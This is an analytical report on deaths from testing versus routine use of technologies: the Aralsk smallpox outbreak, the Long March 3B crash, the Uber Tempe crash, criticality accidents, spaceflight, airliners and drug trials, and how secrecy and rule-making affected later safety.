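Smallpox broke out in 1971 in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan, ten years after the last reported case in the Soviet Union. Ten people caught it, and a young woman and two infants, all unvaccinated, died. *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) includes the secret Soviet medical report and an analysis by the physician Alan Zelicoff. Tucker and Zilinskas think the likely source was a field test on Vozrozhdeniye Island, where the Soviet military tested biological weapons.

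The island seemed safe because the wind usually blew from north to south, and the mainland in that direction was about 125 kilometres away. But around 30 July a research ship, the *Lev Berg*, was probably sailing south of the island. Pyotr Burgasov, formerly the Soviet Union's chief sanitary physician, said in 2001 that ships had to stay 40 kilometres away and that this one came within 15. He said a test explosion of 400 grams of smallpox preparation infected a woman collecting samples on deck. If he was right, the 40-kilometre zone may have been large enough but failed because nobody kept the ship out.

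The woman, a fisheries specialist aged 24, told Zelicoff that she fell ill just after reaching home on 11 August. Smallpox usually takes 11 to 15 days to appear, so she was probably infected between 27 and 31 July. Those dates fit both the field test and two port calls, on 29 and 31 July, when she went ashore according to the Soviet report. She denied this, saying that only men could leave the ship. The argument that she was not infected in port therefore depends largely on her memory after 31 years and on the lack of any known smallpox in those ports.

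Burgasov is an unreliable witness. He wrongly said that everyone infected had died, and he had earlier promoted a false explanation for a Soviet anthrax outbreak. Rigdon and Fricker, in a later study of the incident, call the evidence for the field test circumstantial. The test still seems the most plausible source, given the ship's route and the lack of a good alternative.

The woman's nine-year-old brother fell ill on 27 August, two more people on 10 September, and six more between 18 September and 2 October. Doctors recognised the disease only on 21 and 22 September, almost six weeks after the first case. By then the size of the original release hardly affected how far the disease could spread. Health workers vaccinated nearly 50,000 people in less than two weeks, isolated hundreds and stopped almost all traffic in and out of the city.

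An infection from a laboratory accident can spread to people outside the laboratory. In 1937, A. L. Berlin, deputy director of a Soviet biological weapons institute, caught plague during a vaccine experiment. Unaware that he was infected, he travelled to Moscow to report on his progress. He infected two other people, and all three died.

### Long March 3B: an explosion in the wrong place

China's Long March 3B rocket first flew on 15 February 1996, from a launch centre near Xichang in Sichuan. It veered off course two seconds after lift-off and hit a hillside 20 seconds later, 1,850 metres from the pad. The Space Review's *Mist around the CZ-3B disaster (part 1)* reports that investigators traced the failure to a poor joint between gold and aluminium in the guidance system.

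NASA (2005) estimated that the explosion was equivalent to 20 to 50 tons of TNT. A 50-ton blast would reach only 36 percent farther than a 20-ton one. The location mattered much more, because the rocket had carried its fuel to within about a kilometre of Mayelin, the largest village nearby.

A safety rule may have contributed. According to Chen, in *Mist around the CZ-3B disaster (part 2)*, the centre disabled the rocket's self-destruct system for the first 15 seconds of flight so that a failing rocket would not damage the launch site. That left controllers only seven seconds to destroy this one, and it allowed an out-of-control rocket to fly towards people's homes.

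The official toll was 6 dead and 57 injured, with more than 80 houses damaged. Two of the dead were rocket engineers, and the others seem to have been villagers. NASA mentions personal accounts of more than 100 deaths, and Western rumours went as high as 500. On the evening before the launch, an American engineer saw dozens of people, perhaps hundreds, outside the main gate, close to where the rocket later fell.

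Chen replies that the crowd had hours to leave, and that the centre had been evacuating villages before launches since 1984. Mayelin probably had between 500 and 1,000 residents in 1996 and kept growing afterwards, which would be hard to explain if 500 had died. Most of the people who stayed in a building about 200 metres from the crash also survived. These are good reasons to reject a toll of several hundred, but they don't rule out dozens of deaths. The best evidence that the villagers left comes from interviews about the centre's usual practice, and Chen acknowledges that some people, mostly elderly, always refused to go.

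### Tempe: a test among the public

Uber's test car was driving in ordinary traffic, with no exclusion zone around it. Elaine Herzberg, the woman it killed, depended on the car's software and its operator to avoid hitting her.

The NTSB found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also set it to brake in an emergency only if braking would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it left the response to the operator. The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

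An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react. But people are poor at watching for rare failures in an automatic system, and they become less vigilant as the system improves. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, to avoid possible interference between radars, and about five months before the crash it had gone from two operators in each car to one.

The NTSB listed Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, as a contributing factor. But a test on a public road has to allow for unpredictable behavior, because other road users do not know they are part of the test.

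Uber could have found this fault without endangering anyone. A British research centre later recreated the crash on a closed track, using a dummy with a bicycle, and a standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed considerably. Someone crossing a road in the wrong place is a well-known hazard that can be tested this way, although track tests cannot replace all driving in traffic.

### How often tests stay contained

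Most test accidents did not hurt outsiders. SL-1, Apollo 1, the Rennes trial and the Nedelin disaster killed only insiders. The Washington Poison Center counts at least 1,987 open-air chemical tests at Dugway. If the one that killed the sheep was the only escape, about one test in 2,000 led to an escape.

The true rate could be higher, because VX has no smell or taste and an escape can go unnoticed. The Army said in 1968 that it had no evidence of a toxic cloud leaving the range, but such evidence depended on what was downwind and whether anyone looked. Even when harm is visible, its cause can remain in dispute. Utah State Archives' *Downwind in Utah* describes how ranchers near Cedar City blamed nuclear fallout for heavy sheep losses in 1953, while most of the experts the Atomic Energy Commission consulted rejected that explanation.

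The accidents at Dugway, Aralsk, Xichang and Tempe cannot be used to estimate a rate for test accidents in general, since they became known because the harm reached outsiders or their property. They show that allowing for a larger release is not always enough to protect outsiders. The testers at Dugway knew how much agent the aircraft carried, and the engineers at Xichang knew how much fuel was in the rocket.

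A low rate of escapes is also more reassuring for some tests than for others. One escape in 2,000 may be tolerable if the worst result is a poisoned valley. But a single escape of a contagious disease could do more harm than all the other accidents combined, and a long record of contained tests with chemicals or explosives provides little evidence about that risk.

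## How many deaths come from development and how many from routine use

Deaths from testing can be measured as a share of all the deaths a technology causes, or as a rate per person exposed, per flight or per year of operation, which can be compared with the rate in routine use. The two measures can give opposite answers about whether testing or routine use is deadlier.

Suppose that 100 people take a new drug in trials and it kills one of them. Doctors then prescribe it to a million patients, and it kills 100. The trials account for 1 of the 101 deaths, or about 1 percent. But each volunteer ran a risk of 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 10,000 for each patient, so the trials were 100 times as dangerous. If *r* is the death rate in testing divided by the rate in use, and *e* is the number of people exposed in testing divided by the number exposed in use, then

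*test-phase share = re/(1 + re)*

In the example *r* is 100 and *e* is 1/10,000, so *re* is 0.01. A technology with millions of users has such a small *e* that testing's share of deaths will be small unless testing is extraordinarily dangerous. The share also falls with time. After the first 10,000 patients in routine use, the drug would have killed about one of them, and the trials would have accounted for half of all deaths so far.

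The share of deaths from each source shows where the most lives could be saved, but anyone deciding whether to run the next test, or to volunteer for it, needs the death rate.

### Criticality accidents

Two surveys sort criticality accidents by the kind of work people were doing. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents* (1971) covers accidents at the commission's own sites, and the survey by McLaughlin and colleagues covers accidents worldwide. Processing here means making, purifying or recovering uranium and plutonium without intending a chain reaction.

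| Survey | Type of work | Accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| US commission sites, 1943–1970 | Experiments | 14 | 2 |
| US commission sites, 1943–1970 | Reactors | 5 | 3 |
| US commission sites, 1943–1970 | Processing | 6 | 1 |
| Worldwide, 1945–1999 | Experiments and research reactors | 38 | 12 |
| Worldwide, 1945–1999 | Processing | 22 | 9 |

The commission reports 26 accidents, although its three groups add up to 25. It left out privately run plants, so it did not count a worker who died at a fuel plant in Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, in 1964. With that death included, experiments and reactors account for five of seven American deaths.

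Development accounts for 12 of the 21 deaths worldwide, or 57 percent. Counting SL-1 as routine use would lower that share to 43 percent, and counting the 1958 Mayak accident as an experiment would raise it to 71 percent.

Later events add to the deaths from testing. The American Nuclear Society's *ANS hosts webinar on criticality safety standards* (2026) still counts 22 processing accidents and nine deaths, with the last accident in 1999. But in August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile range on the White Sea killed five employees of the state nuclear company and reportedly two military personnel, according to *U.S. Reveals Assessment of Russian Explosion* (Bugos, 2019). *General Debate Statement* (DiNanno, 2019) gave the US government's view that a nuclear reaction caused the explosion. A crew was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile that had lain on the seabed since a failed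 test. DiNanno called the explosion a criticality accident in an interview with The Washington Times (2019). The Russian company mentioned only "isotopic sources of fuel", so the cause is less certain than the deaths.

The worldwide survey also omits an accident from routine use. In 1985, a Soviet submarine's reactor surged out of control during refuelling at a dockyard in Chazhma Bay, and the explosion killed ten people. If both omitted explosions are counted, testing and routine use each account for 19 deaths.

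Eleven accidents with experiments and research reactors, two of them fatal, happened before the first known processing accident in March 1953. Nobody died in a processing accident until 1957, so for more than a decade every criticality death occurred in the test phase.

Processing accidents then became common. Fifteen of the 22 happened between 1957 and 1965, when production was growing quickly and, McLaughlin and colleagues suggest, attention to safety had not kept up. After the mid-1960s the frequency fell about tenfold, to roughly one accident a decade. The reviewers credit managers who hired criticality specialists and replaced wide tanks with narrow vessels, which lose too many neutrons to sustain a chain reaction easily. This record is some of the best numerical support for the gradual-failure view in the history of nuclear technology, since the failures came in use and people corrected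 them. But some of the early accidents were serious. The one at Mayak in 1958 killed three people, although physicists had known for 12 years how a burst of neutrons harms someone standing nearby.

Nobody has counted the experiments or the batches of material, so there are no exact death rates, but each experiment done by hand must have been far more dangerous than each batch processed in a plant. At Los Alamos, two people died in some hundreds of experiments done by hand. A plant that handled a few batches a day would process several hundred in months, so at the same death rate it would have killed somebody every year. Processing plants around the world killed nine people in half a century.

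Once an accident had begun, though, processing was slightly more deadly, with 0.41 deaths per accident compared with 0.32. The NCSD Education Committee's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2006), a fact sheet from the American Nuclear Society, offers an explanation. People working on experiments and reactors expected a chain reaction, so they had some shielding or distance, while processing workers had neither. All nine processing workers who died were within about a metre of the material. The fact sheet overstates how well the early experimenters were protected, since Daghlian and Slotin had no shielding, but its explanation fits most later cases. At the commission's sites, 12 of the unplanned bursts happened behind heavy shielding or far from people.

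Some of the processing accidents look like test accidents too. The plant at Wood River Junction had been open for 131 days when its accident happened. At Elektrostal, near Moscow, workers had spent a year converting uranium enriched to 2 percent before they switched to 6.5 percent in October 1965. They had planned to add a third filter to keep uranium oxide out of the vacuum system, but restarted without it. Twelve days later, oxide that had collected in a water tank went critical. Nobody was seriously exposed. The switch made this a first test of the process at the higher enrichment, although everyone involved would have called it production. McLaughlin and colleagues note that many processing accidents happened during non-routine work, but think the numbers are too small for a firm conclusion.

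### Reactors and other sources of radiation

For reactors, the share of deaths that came from development depends almost entirely on the toll from Chernobyl. Of the early reactors, only SL-1 and the one at Vinča killed anyone at once, four people in all. A United Nations release from 2005, reprinted as Scoop's *Chernobyl*, attributed fewer than 50 deaths directly to radiation from Chernobyl by that year and put the eventual toll at up to 4,000. WHO's *Chernobyl* reports 4,000 cases of thyroid cancer, mainly in children, nine of them fatal. The early reactors therefore account for about 7 percent of the total if Chernobyl's toll is taken as 50, and 0.1 percent if it is taken as 4,000.

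That favours the gradual-failure view, but only if Chernobyl counts as routine use. If it counts as a test accident, because staff were running an overdue test, the test-phase share rises to nearly 100 percent.

The death rates are no clearer. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Fifty deaths over that time is one per 400 reactor-years, and 4,000 deaths is one per five. If the early experimental reactors and prototypes ran for a total of 1,000 reactor-years, which is only a guess, their four deaths come to one per 250. On that guess, they were somewhat more dangerous than power reactors if projected cancer deaths are excluded, and one-fiftieth as dangerous if they are included. Prototypes were also much smaller, so their reactor-years are hardly comparable to those of power reactors.

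Routine use does dominate radiation deaths more broadly. Johnston's Archive, an admittedly incomplete list of events that caused acute radiation injury, records 251 deaths outside war. Radiotherapy accidents caused 70 of them, more than twice as many as all the criticality accidents on the list. Far more people have received radiotherapy than have ever stood beside a critical assembly.

### Crewed spaceflight

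The table covers people who died in spacecraft, rocket planes or test chambers. It leaves out six who died in training, five of them in jet crashes.

| Phase | Accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ground tests | Soviet pressure chamber, 1961; Apollo 1, 1967 | 4 |
| Test flights | Soyuz 1, 1967; X-15 rocket plane, 1967; SpaceShipTwo, 2014 | 3 |
| Missions | Soyuz 11, 1971; Space Shuttles *Challenger*, 1986, and *Columbia*, 2003 | 17 |

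Testing accounts for 7 of the 24 deaths, or 29 percent. If the Space Shuttle was still experimental, its 14 deaths also count as testing deaths, which raises the share to 88 percent.

The *Challenger* and *Columbia* deaths belong with the missions under this report's definition of routine use, so 29 percent is the more consistent figure. *Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight and *Columbia* on its 113th, and both were doing the work NASA had built them for. There is still a decent case for counting these deaths under development. NASA declared the Shuttle operational in 1982 after four flights, whereas a new airliner often makes more than a thousand before it carries passengers, and the board that investigated the loss of *Columbia* considered the Shuttle still developmental.

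The Shuttle is not good evidence for the gradual-failure view, even if its flights count as routine use. Small failures did come first, as the view predicts, but NASA kept flying without removing the dangers behind them. Hot gas had damaged the booster seals on flights before *Challenger*, and in 1988 insulation that broke off a booster damaged more than 700 heat-shield tiles on *Atlantis*. Seal damage and breakaway insulation each later killed a crew of seven.

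First flights may be more dangerous than later ones. Of the first ten kinds of spacecraft to carry people into orbit, one, Soyuz, killed its pilot on its first crewed flight. Of roughly 400 other human spaceflights, four were fatal, or 1 in 100. The first-flight rate is ten times higher, but it is based on a single accident. One failure in ten attempts is compatible with a true risk anywhere from 0.3 to 45 percent, so these figures cannot rule out that first flights are no more dangerous than the others.

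Counting deaths on the ground makes testing look worse. The Soviet R-16 missile killed at least 54 people during its development, and a Brazilian rocket that had never reached orbit killed 21 in 2003. The two worst launch-pad accidents with Soviet rockets already in service killed 48 people in 1980 and 9 in 1973.

### Airliners

Of the machines covered here, airliners best fit the idea that deaths come from routine use rather than development. Nobody died in flight tests of the Boeing 737 MAX, but two crashes in airline service, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

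An Airbus A330 crashed on a test flight at Toulouse in 1994 while its crew were simulating an engine failure, killing all seven people aboard. Two A330 crashes in airline service, in 2009 and 2010, killed 331, so testing accounts for about 2 percent of the deaths in these three accidents. But testing was much more dangerous per hour. If, in round numbers, Airbus flew 5,000 hours of tests and airlines have flown the A330 for 50 million hours, testing had one fatal crash per 5,000 hours and airline service had one per 25 million, a 5,000-fold difference. The difference is usually smaller, because most modern airliners finish their tests without a fatal crash.

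The 737 MAX only partly supports the gradual-failure view. Its deaths came in routine use, but they did not start small, as the first crash killed 189 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft had passed its flight tests with that weakness.

### Medicines

The trials in London, Rennes and the United States that went badly wrong killed six people, or ten if fialuridine also caused the four suspicious deaths in its earlier trials. Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, may have killed several thousand times as many. David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, told the US Senate in 2004 that it had probably caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, and that 30 to 40 percent of those affected had died, which implies 26,000 to 56,000 deaths.

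Ten deaths is far too low a total for all drug trials. In the pooled trials of cancer drugs in children, 2 percent of the 4,604 patients died from side effects, or about 90 children. But Vioxx was also only one drug, so routine use almost certainly still caused more deaths than trials did.

About 20 million Americans took Vioxx, so on Graham's figures it killed between 1 in 360 and 1 in 760 of them. Fialuridine killed 5 of the 15 patients in its last trial, and BIA 10-2474 killed 1 of the 90 people who took it, but the average early trial is safer than these disasters. In Pfizer's trials, about 3 healthy volunteers in 1,000 had a serious adverse event, and most such events are not fatal, so an average volunteer was probably less likely to die than a Vioxx patient. The comparison is not quite fair, because volunteers are young and healthy and take a drug for days, while many Vioxx patients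 were older and took it for months or years. Still, routine use seems to have been more dangerous per person than testing in this case, largely because researchers choose healthy people, watch them closely and stop early.

There was also an early warning about Vioxx in 2000, when a Merck trial found more heart attacks among patients taking it than among those taking an older painkiller. Merck argued that the older drug protected the heart, and it kept selling Vioxx for four more years.

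### What distorts the counts

Delayed deaths are the largest problem in counting deaths from anything involving radiation. Johnston's Archive attributes one acute radiation death to nuclear weapon tests, and three more to blast or heat. The projection for the Marshall Islands alone is about 170 extra cancers, though not all would be fatal. The worldwide survey's count of 12 deaths omits two bystanders at Los Alamos who later died of leukaemia. Johnston's Archive also lists 195,000 deaths from the bombs dropped on Japan, but these do not belong in a count of failures because the bombs worked as their users intended. Including them would make the share from testing negligible.

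Secrecy probably lowers the death counts for both development and routine use. The Soviet government concealed fatal accidents in testing and in service, and some may still be unknown.

The choice of technologies also biases the comparison. Airliners, power reactors and approved medicines all made it through testing and gained many users, so most of the deaths they caused were bound to come later. Such comparisons usually leave out technologies abandoned after an early accident, which caused few deaths in total, nearly all of them during testing.

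Fialuridine is the clearest example. All of its known deaths happened in trials, because researchers stopped developing the drug before it reached the market. If it had been sold and had killed a third of 10,000 patients, the five deaths in the last trial would have been about 0.15 percent of the total.

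## What secrecy did to learning

Secrecy hides deaths from anyone trying to count them, and can also keep other people from learning how to avoid the same accident. For people to learn from an accident, somebody has to notice it, find the cause and write it down. The account then has to reach people who run similar risks, and they have to change what they do. Investigators inside a secret programme can often complete the early steps, but secrecy makes it harder for the account to reach anyone else.

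| Event | When it became public | Who lacked the information | What they did without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo fallout, March 1954 | After two weeks, through a Japanese newspaper | The *Lucky Dragon*'s crew and their doctors; Marshall Islanders | The crew fished near the test; scientists in Japan analysed the ash themselves |
| R-16 missile explosion, October 1960 | Officially after 28 years | The local hospital, at first; foreign engineers | Doctors received poisoned men without knowing the poison |
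| Bondarenko's death, March 1961 | After 25 years | NASA | Went on filling crewed cabins with pure oxygen |
| Control-rod effect in Soviet reactors, late 1983 | After nearly 4 years | Chernobyl's operators | Ran a test with almost all the rods raised |
| Nyonoksa explosion, August 2019 | In part, after 2 days | Hospital staff in Arkhangelsk | Treated contaminated men without protective suits |

### Explosions whose survivors reached uninformed doctors

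The R-16 was the first practical Soviet intercontinental missile. On 23 October 1960, crews at the Baikonur test range fuelled the first prototype, and an electrical fault then burst the wrong set of seals. The corrosive propellant could stay aboard for only about two days after that, and the crews had no procedure for draining it. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reports that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces, sat 15 to 20 metres from the leaking rocket the next day, with some 250 people around it.

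Half an hour before the planned launch, someone reset a switch that controlled the order of commands aboard the missile. The onboard batteries were already live, so as the switch turned back it ignited the second-stage engine, and the flame burst the fuel tank below. RussianSpaceWeb puts the deaths at 92, while other estimates range from 60 to 150.

Soviet newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials advised the other victims' families to say the same. According to The Space Review's *Unleashing hell*, an Italian news agency reported a rocket explosion that December, and the CIA had connected it to the R-16 by October 1965. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster* reported that the official Soviet media did not publish an account until 1989, when the magazine *Ogonyok* blamed the race to catch up with the Americans.

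People inside the programme did learn from the explosion. A secret commission found that the control system had a design flaw and that resetting the switch before turning on the power would have prevented the fire. It recommended new tests of the control system and a different order of launch preparations. The R-16 flew in February 1961 and entered service that November. Another missile accident killed people at Baikonur in 1963, but it involved a different missile. It is hard to name a later accident that publishing the commission's findings would have prevented.

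Secrecy interfered more directly with the care of the injured. Officials at first refused to tell the local hospital which chemical had poisoned its patients, and doctors had to ask several times. Sixteen of the 49 survivors in hospital later died, though nobody has shown that the delay killed any of them. If the smallpox at Aralsk came from a weapons test, the doctors who took almost six weeks to recognise it also did not know about the test, which was the information that would have helped them most.

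Much the same happened in 2019 after the explosion at Nyonoksa, the Russian missile range on the White Sea. The defence ministry first described an accident with a liquid-fuelled engine. Two days later the state nuclear company acknowledged that five of its employees had died and mentioned isotopes. By then doctors in Arkhangelsk had treated some of the injured, and they later said that nobody had warned them about radioactive contamination. Russia has not published a full explanation of the cause. This probably hinders learning less than it would for a common technology, because almost nobody else builds nuclear-powered missiles. But the hospital staff needed to know about the contamination that same afternoon.

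### Whether news of Bondarenko's death would have changed Apollo

Valentin Bondarenko, 24, was at the end of a ten-day isolation exercise in a pressure chamber. After removing medical sensors, he cleaned his skin with cotton wool soaked in alcohol and threw the wool away without looking. It landed on a hot plate, and flames immediately filled the oxygen-rich chamber. The pressure inside held the hatch shut for at least several minutes, and Bondarenko died that day.

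*Uncovering Soviet Disasters* (Oberg, 1988) traces how the Soviet authorities concealed this death. A cosmonaut's 1977 book included a two-page sketch of "young Valentin" with no hint that he was dead. Émigrés published garbled versions of the story in 1982 and 1984, and the newspaper *Izvestiya* finally reported the death in April 1986.

Oberg argues that knowing an oxygen fire had killed a cosmonaut might have been enough to prevent the Apollo 1 fire. The two accidents were alike in that both cabins contained material that burned fiercely in oxygen, and neither had a quick-release hatch or effective firefighting equipment.

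The main objection is that NASA already had warnings from fires in the United States. Charles, in *Could the CIA have prevented the Apollo 1 fire?*, counts at least seven oxygen-related fires in American test facilities before Apollo 1. Three happened during uncrewed tests of Apollo life-support systems, and another killed two Navy divers in 1965. Four days after the Apollo 1 fire killed three famous astronauts, two Air Force technicians died in a pure-oxygen chamber, so even a well-known accident did not teach everyone in time.

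Charles is probably right. NASA's engineers thought they had eliminated every source of ignition, and they could have dismissed a hot plate and alcohol-soaked cotton as things no Apollo cabin would contain. But unlike the men in the American spaceflight test fires, who escaped, Bondarenko was trapped behind a hatch that pressure held shut, as the Apollo crew would be. Hearing of his death might have led someone to ask how a crew would get out, even if nobody reconsidered the oxygen.

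Oberg's better example is the first spacewalk, in 1965, which nearly killed the cosmonaut Alexei Leonov because he had so much trouble moving about outside. The Soviets publicly claimed that it had been easy. NASA underestimated the difficulty, and in 1966 an American astronaut got into serious trouble in the same way. NASA had much less experience of its own in this case, and the Soviet account was false as well as incomplete. Nobody died, so the example supports the claim that secrecy creates danger, but not that it killed anyone.

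### The ash on the *Lucky Dragon*

Before Bravo, the American government had announced only that it would hold tests in the Pacific in 1954. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the danger area around Bikini was a security zone meant to keep information from enemy nations and had nothing to do with health. The *Lucky Dragon* was 14 miles outside it, and its crew had no warning that a test was imminent. Announcing the date might have kept the boat away, so secrecy may have contributed to Aikichi Kuboyama's death. But even if they had known the date, the crew might have trusted the official boundary and stayed where they were.

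The boat reached port on 14 March, and a Japanese newspaper broke the story two days later. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, then falsely said that the boat had been well inside the danger zone. He also denied that the tests had caused widespread contamination of fish. Okuaki (2019), in *How Japanese scientists confronted the U.S. and Japanese governments*, reports that the commission had no reliable data to support these assurances. It had surveyed such a large area of sea that any radioactivity would have been heavily diluted. Meanwhile, one of the commission's representatives was having tuna checked at Yokohama before export to America. In July, after a cannery on the American West Coast found three radioactive tuna, the State Department decided not to tell even its embassy in Tokyo.

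American specialists would not tell the fishermen's doctors what the ash contained. Kenjiro Kimura's laboratory at Tokyo University collected samples from the boat and, working day and night, identified 27 radioactive substances within about a month, including strontium-89. The chemists hoped this would help doctors locate the substances in the patients' bodies and remove them. The same spring, Japan's Fisheries Agency sent a ship, the *Shunkotsu Maru*, on a 51-day voyage that first established how much of the ocean was contaminated.

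Kuboyama died in September, about five months after Kimura's team finished, so the missing analysis probably did not affect whether he survived. Mistrust also kept information from the Americans. The Japan Times' *U.S. fumed over lack of access to victims* (2004) describes a declassified report in which US officials complained that Japan would not let them examine the crew. The patients feared that the Americans would treat them as experimental material, and the report's remark that "accidentally an experiment was performed on 23 unfortunate men" suggests that this fear had some basis.

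The Marshall Islanders had no laboratory of their own and depended on what American officials told them. When they petitioned the United Nations in April, the United States claimed in reply that there was no medical reason to expect permanent effects on their health. Popular Mechanics reports that the doctors studying them had orders to discuss their findings only with people who had a "need to know".

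Withholding the composition of the ash had a real military reason, because it held clues to the bomb's design. A reader of Wellerstein's blog points out that samples from the boat helped the physicist Joseph Rotblat work out how the weapon functioned, and Wellerstein calls Rotblat's 1955 explanation pretty good for its time. But the false statements about the boat's position protected no design secret, so this reason cannot justify them. Wellerstein thinks Strauss was trying to reassure people rather than tell the truth.

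### The control rods before Chernobyl

Soviet engineers discovered a serious fault in the RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, more than two years before it contributed to the disaster there. Each of the reactor's main control rods had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbs neutrons. When operators raised a rod all the way, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Fully lowering the rod took 18 seconds and replaced that water with graphite. Since graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction at the bottom of the core could speed up before the absorber arrived.

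Staff measured this effect in late 1983 while starting up the first reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and Unit 4 at Chernobyl. It was the kind of small, harmless, early warning that the gradual-failure view relies on. The website Forgotten Chernobyl has published a translated letter about the effect, dated 2 February 1984. The site credits the letter to Ignalina's operators, but the letterhead is that of the institute that designed the reactor. The mailing list includes the directors of four nuclear plants, among them Chernobyl's.

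The letter would not have alarmed them. The largest effect it reports is 3 percent of a dollar (one dollar is the gap between criticality and prompt criticality), and it calls this "a known phenomenon". It says the effect had never appeared when all the rods went in together, because some were always partway down already and cancelled it out. That no longer applied if operators raised almost all the rods to the top, as they did at Chernobyl on the night of the accident.

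The designers proposed redesigning the rods and limiting how many operators could raise completely. The IAEA's advisers found that neither happened before the accident, apparently because many people believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. A Soviet commission later cited calculations that an emergency shutdown would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds if only seven rods' worth of absorption were left in the core. The advisers think the shutdown on 26 April 1986 was probably a decisive factor in the explosion.

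Secrecy removed outside pressure to fix the fault and kept operators from knowledge that might have made them more careful. Few operators would have raised nearly every control rod if they had known that the shutdown button could briefly increase the reactor's power. But secrecy does not explain why the designers failed to act on a fault they had described themselves. The remedy was not especially difficult, since they announced a set of fixes less than a month and a half after the explosion, including keeping the rods 1.2 metres inside the core.

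The evidence of concealment is clearer for an earlier accident. In November 1975 the first RBMK, near Leningrad, lost a fuel channel and released radioactive material. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. A government commission understood that the reactor's design was at fault and discussed the need for a faster shutdown system, but nobody told the staff at other plants, including Chernobyl. Of all these cases, this one best supports the claim that secrecy led to later deaths, although the designers did know about the fault and could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster without telling anyone.

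The concealment continued after the explosion. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the operators and left out the rod effect. Some Western analysts then had trouble reproducing the power surge from the Soviet data, so they looked for a missing cause and proposed the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987.

### Warnings that nobody hid

People also ignored accidents that were public knowledge. The United States published the lessons of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, including the need to study operating experience and train operators better. The IAEA's director general later wrote that the Chernobyl accident showed that the Soviet Union had not acted on them. Charles describes how NASA was similarly slow to apply a Soviet lesson. After three cosmonauts died in 1971 because their cabin lost air during re-entry, later Soyuz crews wore pressure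 suits for the return. NASA knew this, but it gave Shuttle crews similar protection only after the loss of *Challenger* 15 years later.

These cases make it less likely that publishing any particular secret would have prevented the next accident. But they mostly concern organisations that were judging their own machines and had plans and budgets to protect. Outsiders can respond quite differently, as the Japanese chemists did when they obtained the ash.

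## Which safety rules followed, and how quickly

Organisations that ignored other people's accidents usually changed their rules after one of their own. In the table, the delay runs from the accident to the day somebody with authority announced, adopted or signed the rule, or first put the new method or equipment to use.

| Accident | What changed | When | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daghlian, 21 August 1945 | No hazardous experiments alone | Before Slotin's accident | Under 9 months |
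| Slotin, 21 May 1946 | Remote control of critical assemblies | First experiment 13 April 1947 | 11 months |
| Castle Bravo, 1 March 1954 | Treaty against nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | 5 August 1963 | 9 years 5 months |
| SL-1, 3 January 1961 | No reactor to go critical on one control rod | June 1961 | 5 months |
| USS Thresher, 10 April 1963 | SUBSAFE, a certification programme for submarines | Created June 1963; criterion issued 20 December | 2 months; 8 months |
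| Apollo 1, 27 January 1967 | All tests in pure oxygen classed as hazardous | By 28 December 1967 | At most 11 months |
| Apollo 1 | Nitrogen in the cabin on the launch pad | March 1968 | About 14 months |
| Apollo 1 | Quick-opening hatch | First crewed flight, October 1968 | 20 months |
| Dugway, 13 March 1968 | Legal limits on open-air tests of lethal chemicals | 19 November 1969 | 20 months |
| TGN1412, 13 March 2006 | European guidelines on first-in-human trials | July 2007 | 16 months |
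| BIA 10-2474, 10 January 2016 | Revised guidelines | 20 July 2017 | 18 months |

The table leaves out accidents that led to no clear rule, so it probably makes rule-making look faster than it is. A long delay matters less if the dangerous work stops in the meantime. Los Alamos suspended assembly by hand while it built a safer laboratory, the Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive, and NASA flew no astronauts until it had changed the spacecraft. By contrast, the United States exploded its next hydrogen bomb 26 days after Bravo.

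### Remote control and the single rod

Daghlian was working alone on the night of his accident, which was unusual. His death led to a ban on working alone, but people continued the usual practice of assembling critical masses by hand. Paxton (1978), in *Thirty Years at Pajarito Canyon Site*, attributes this to the urgency of the work. The war cannot fully explain it, because Japan had announced its surrender about a week before the accident. A colleague could have called for help sooner, but would probably not have been able to catch the brick that Daghlian dropped.

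After Slotin's accident, the laboratory's deputy director, Darol Froman, stopped all manual assembly until the work could be done remotely. In the new arrangement, which Malenfant describes in *Lest We Forget*, the operators sat a quarter of a mile from the experiment, and a third crew member only watched for mistakes. The machines relied on gravity to make the assembly safe if something failed.

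By 1978 remote control had made eight accidental bursts of radiation harmless. It also let the physicists create bursts deliberately for new experiments. From 1953 they drove a bare uranium sphere, Lady Godiva, past prompt criticality about a thousand times.

The rule that followed SL-1 requires a reactor to stay below criticality even with any one of its control rods fully withdrawn. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Shutdown margin* gives the modern version, in which engineers measure how far a reactor is below criticality assuming its strongest rod is fully withdrawn. SL-1 had no such margin, because withdrawing its central rod alone could start the reaction.

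Idaho National Laboratory reports that the Atomic Energy Commission surveyed all 47 licensed reactors in the country and restricted how some of them could operate. The commission also ordered detailed written procedures for low-power experiments. One supervisor remembered two-page procedures growing into thick books. Some reactors at the Idaho site stayed shut for two years.

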